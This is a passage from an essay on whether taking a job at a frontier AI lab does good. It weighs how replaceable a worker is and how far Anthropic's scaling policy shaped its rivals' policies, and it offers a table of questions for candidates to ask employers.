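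There is some evidence that the substitutes differ. When 80,000 Hours revised its review, AI Lab Watch, a site that scored companies on how they handle extreme risks, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. The reply is therefore more persuasive if Anthropic's staff and money would otherwise have gone to Meta than if they would have gone to OpenAI.

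Anthropic's best-known claim to have improved its rivals' practices is based on its 2023 responsible scaling policy, which promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. 80,000 Hours writes that the policy "seems to have influenced" OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both of which followed within a year.

That is plausible, but the review's only evidence is that the rivals' policies came later and were similar. Others were also pushing for such policies. The nonprofit now called METR had worked out the idea, and the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have adopted something similar anyway, perhaps later or in a weaker form.

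The comparison also depends on what Anthropic's founders would have done if they hadn't started the company. Seven people left OpenAI to found it, partly because of differences over safety. If they had stayed, they might or might not have persuaded OpenAI to adopt such a policy.

Suppose Anthropic's example led its rivals to adopt their policies a year earlier. Anthropic can then take credit for what those policies achieved in that year, just as its critics can blame it for speeding up OpenAI's release of a chatbot by some months. It can't claim all the benefit of the policies while treating ChatGPT as inevitable. A policy achieves something only when it changes what a lab does, which is why 80,000 Hours advises candidates to look at decisions that required a sacrifice from the lab rather than at its statements.

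### What to ask an employer

In 2015 Todd suggested asking employers what they would do if they could not hire you. At a frontier lab, a candidate could break that down into questions about things that have already happened, which are harder for a recruiter to answer with flattery:

| Question | Answer that suggests a high replacement rate | Answer that suggests a low one |
|---|---|---|
| How long has the post been open? | Two weeks | Eight months, with several failed searches |
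| What happened the last time someone declined an offer like this? | The runner-up started the next month | The team dropped the project |
| If two finalists are equally good, can you hire both? | No, the team has one place | Yes, we hire everyone who is good enough |
| What limits the team's progress? | Chips | People with this skill |
| What has someone in this job decided against their manager's first wishes? | Nothing anyone can recall | A delayed release or a cancelled experiment |
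| Who would do this safety work if your team did not? | Two other labs have similar projects | Nobody has the models or the data |

The harder a worker would be to replace, the more difference they make by taking a job, whether the job is helpful or harmful. A candidate who is told that the team can't find anyone else should therefore consider this when estimating both the good they would do and how much they would speed up AI. It helps to write down beforehand which answers would lead them to refuse the job. Todd recommended that people already at a lab make a similar written commitment to close friends about what they would do if the company crossed a certain line.

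Candidates for safety jobs should also ask whether the company could move them to other work. 80,000 Hours had heard of companies suggesting other roles to applicants for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks. Former employees and people who turned the company down may answer more frankly than a hiring manager.

The employer can't say what the runner-up would do if rejected, though this may matter more than anything else on the list. Recruiters at other labs may have a better idea, because they know how long similar jobs at their own labs have been open.
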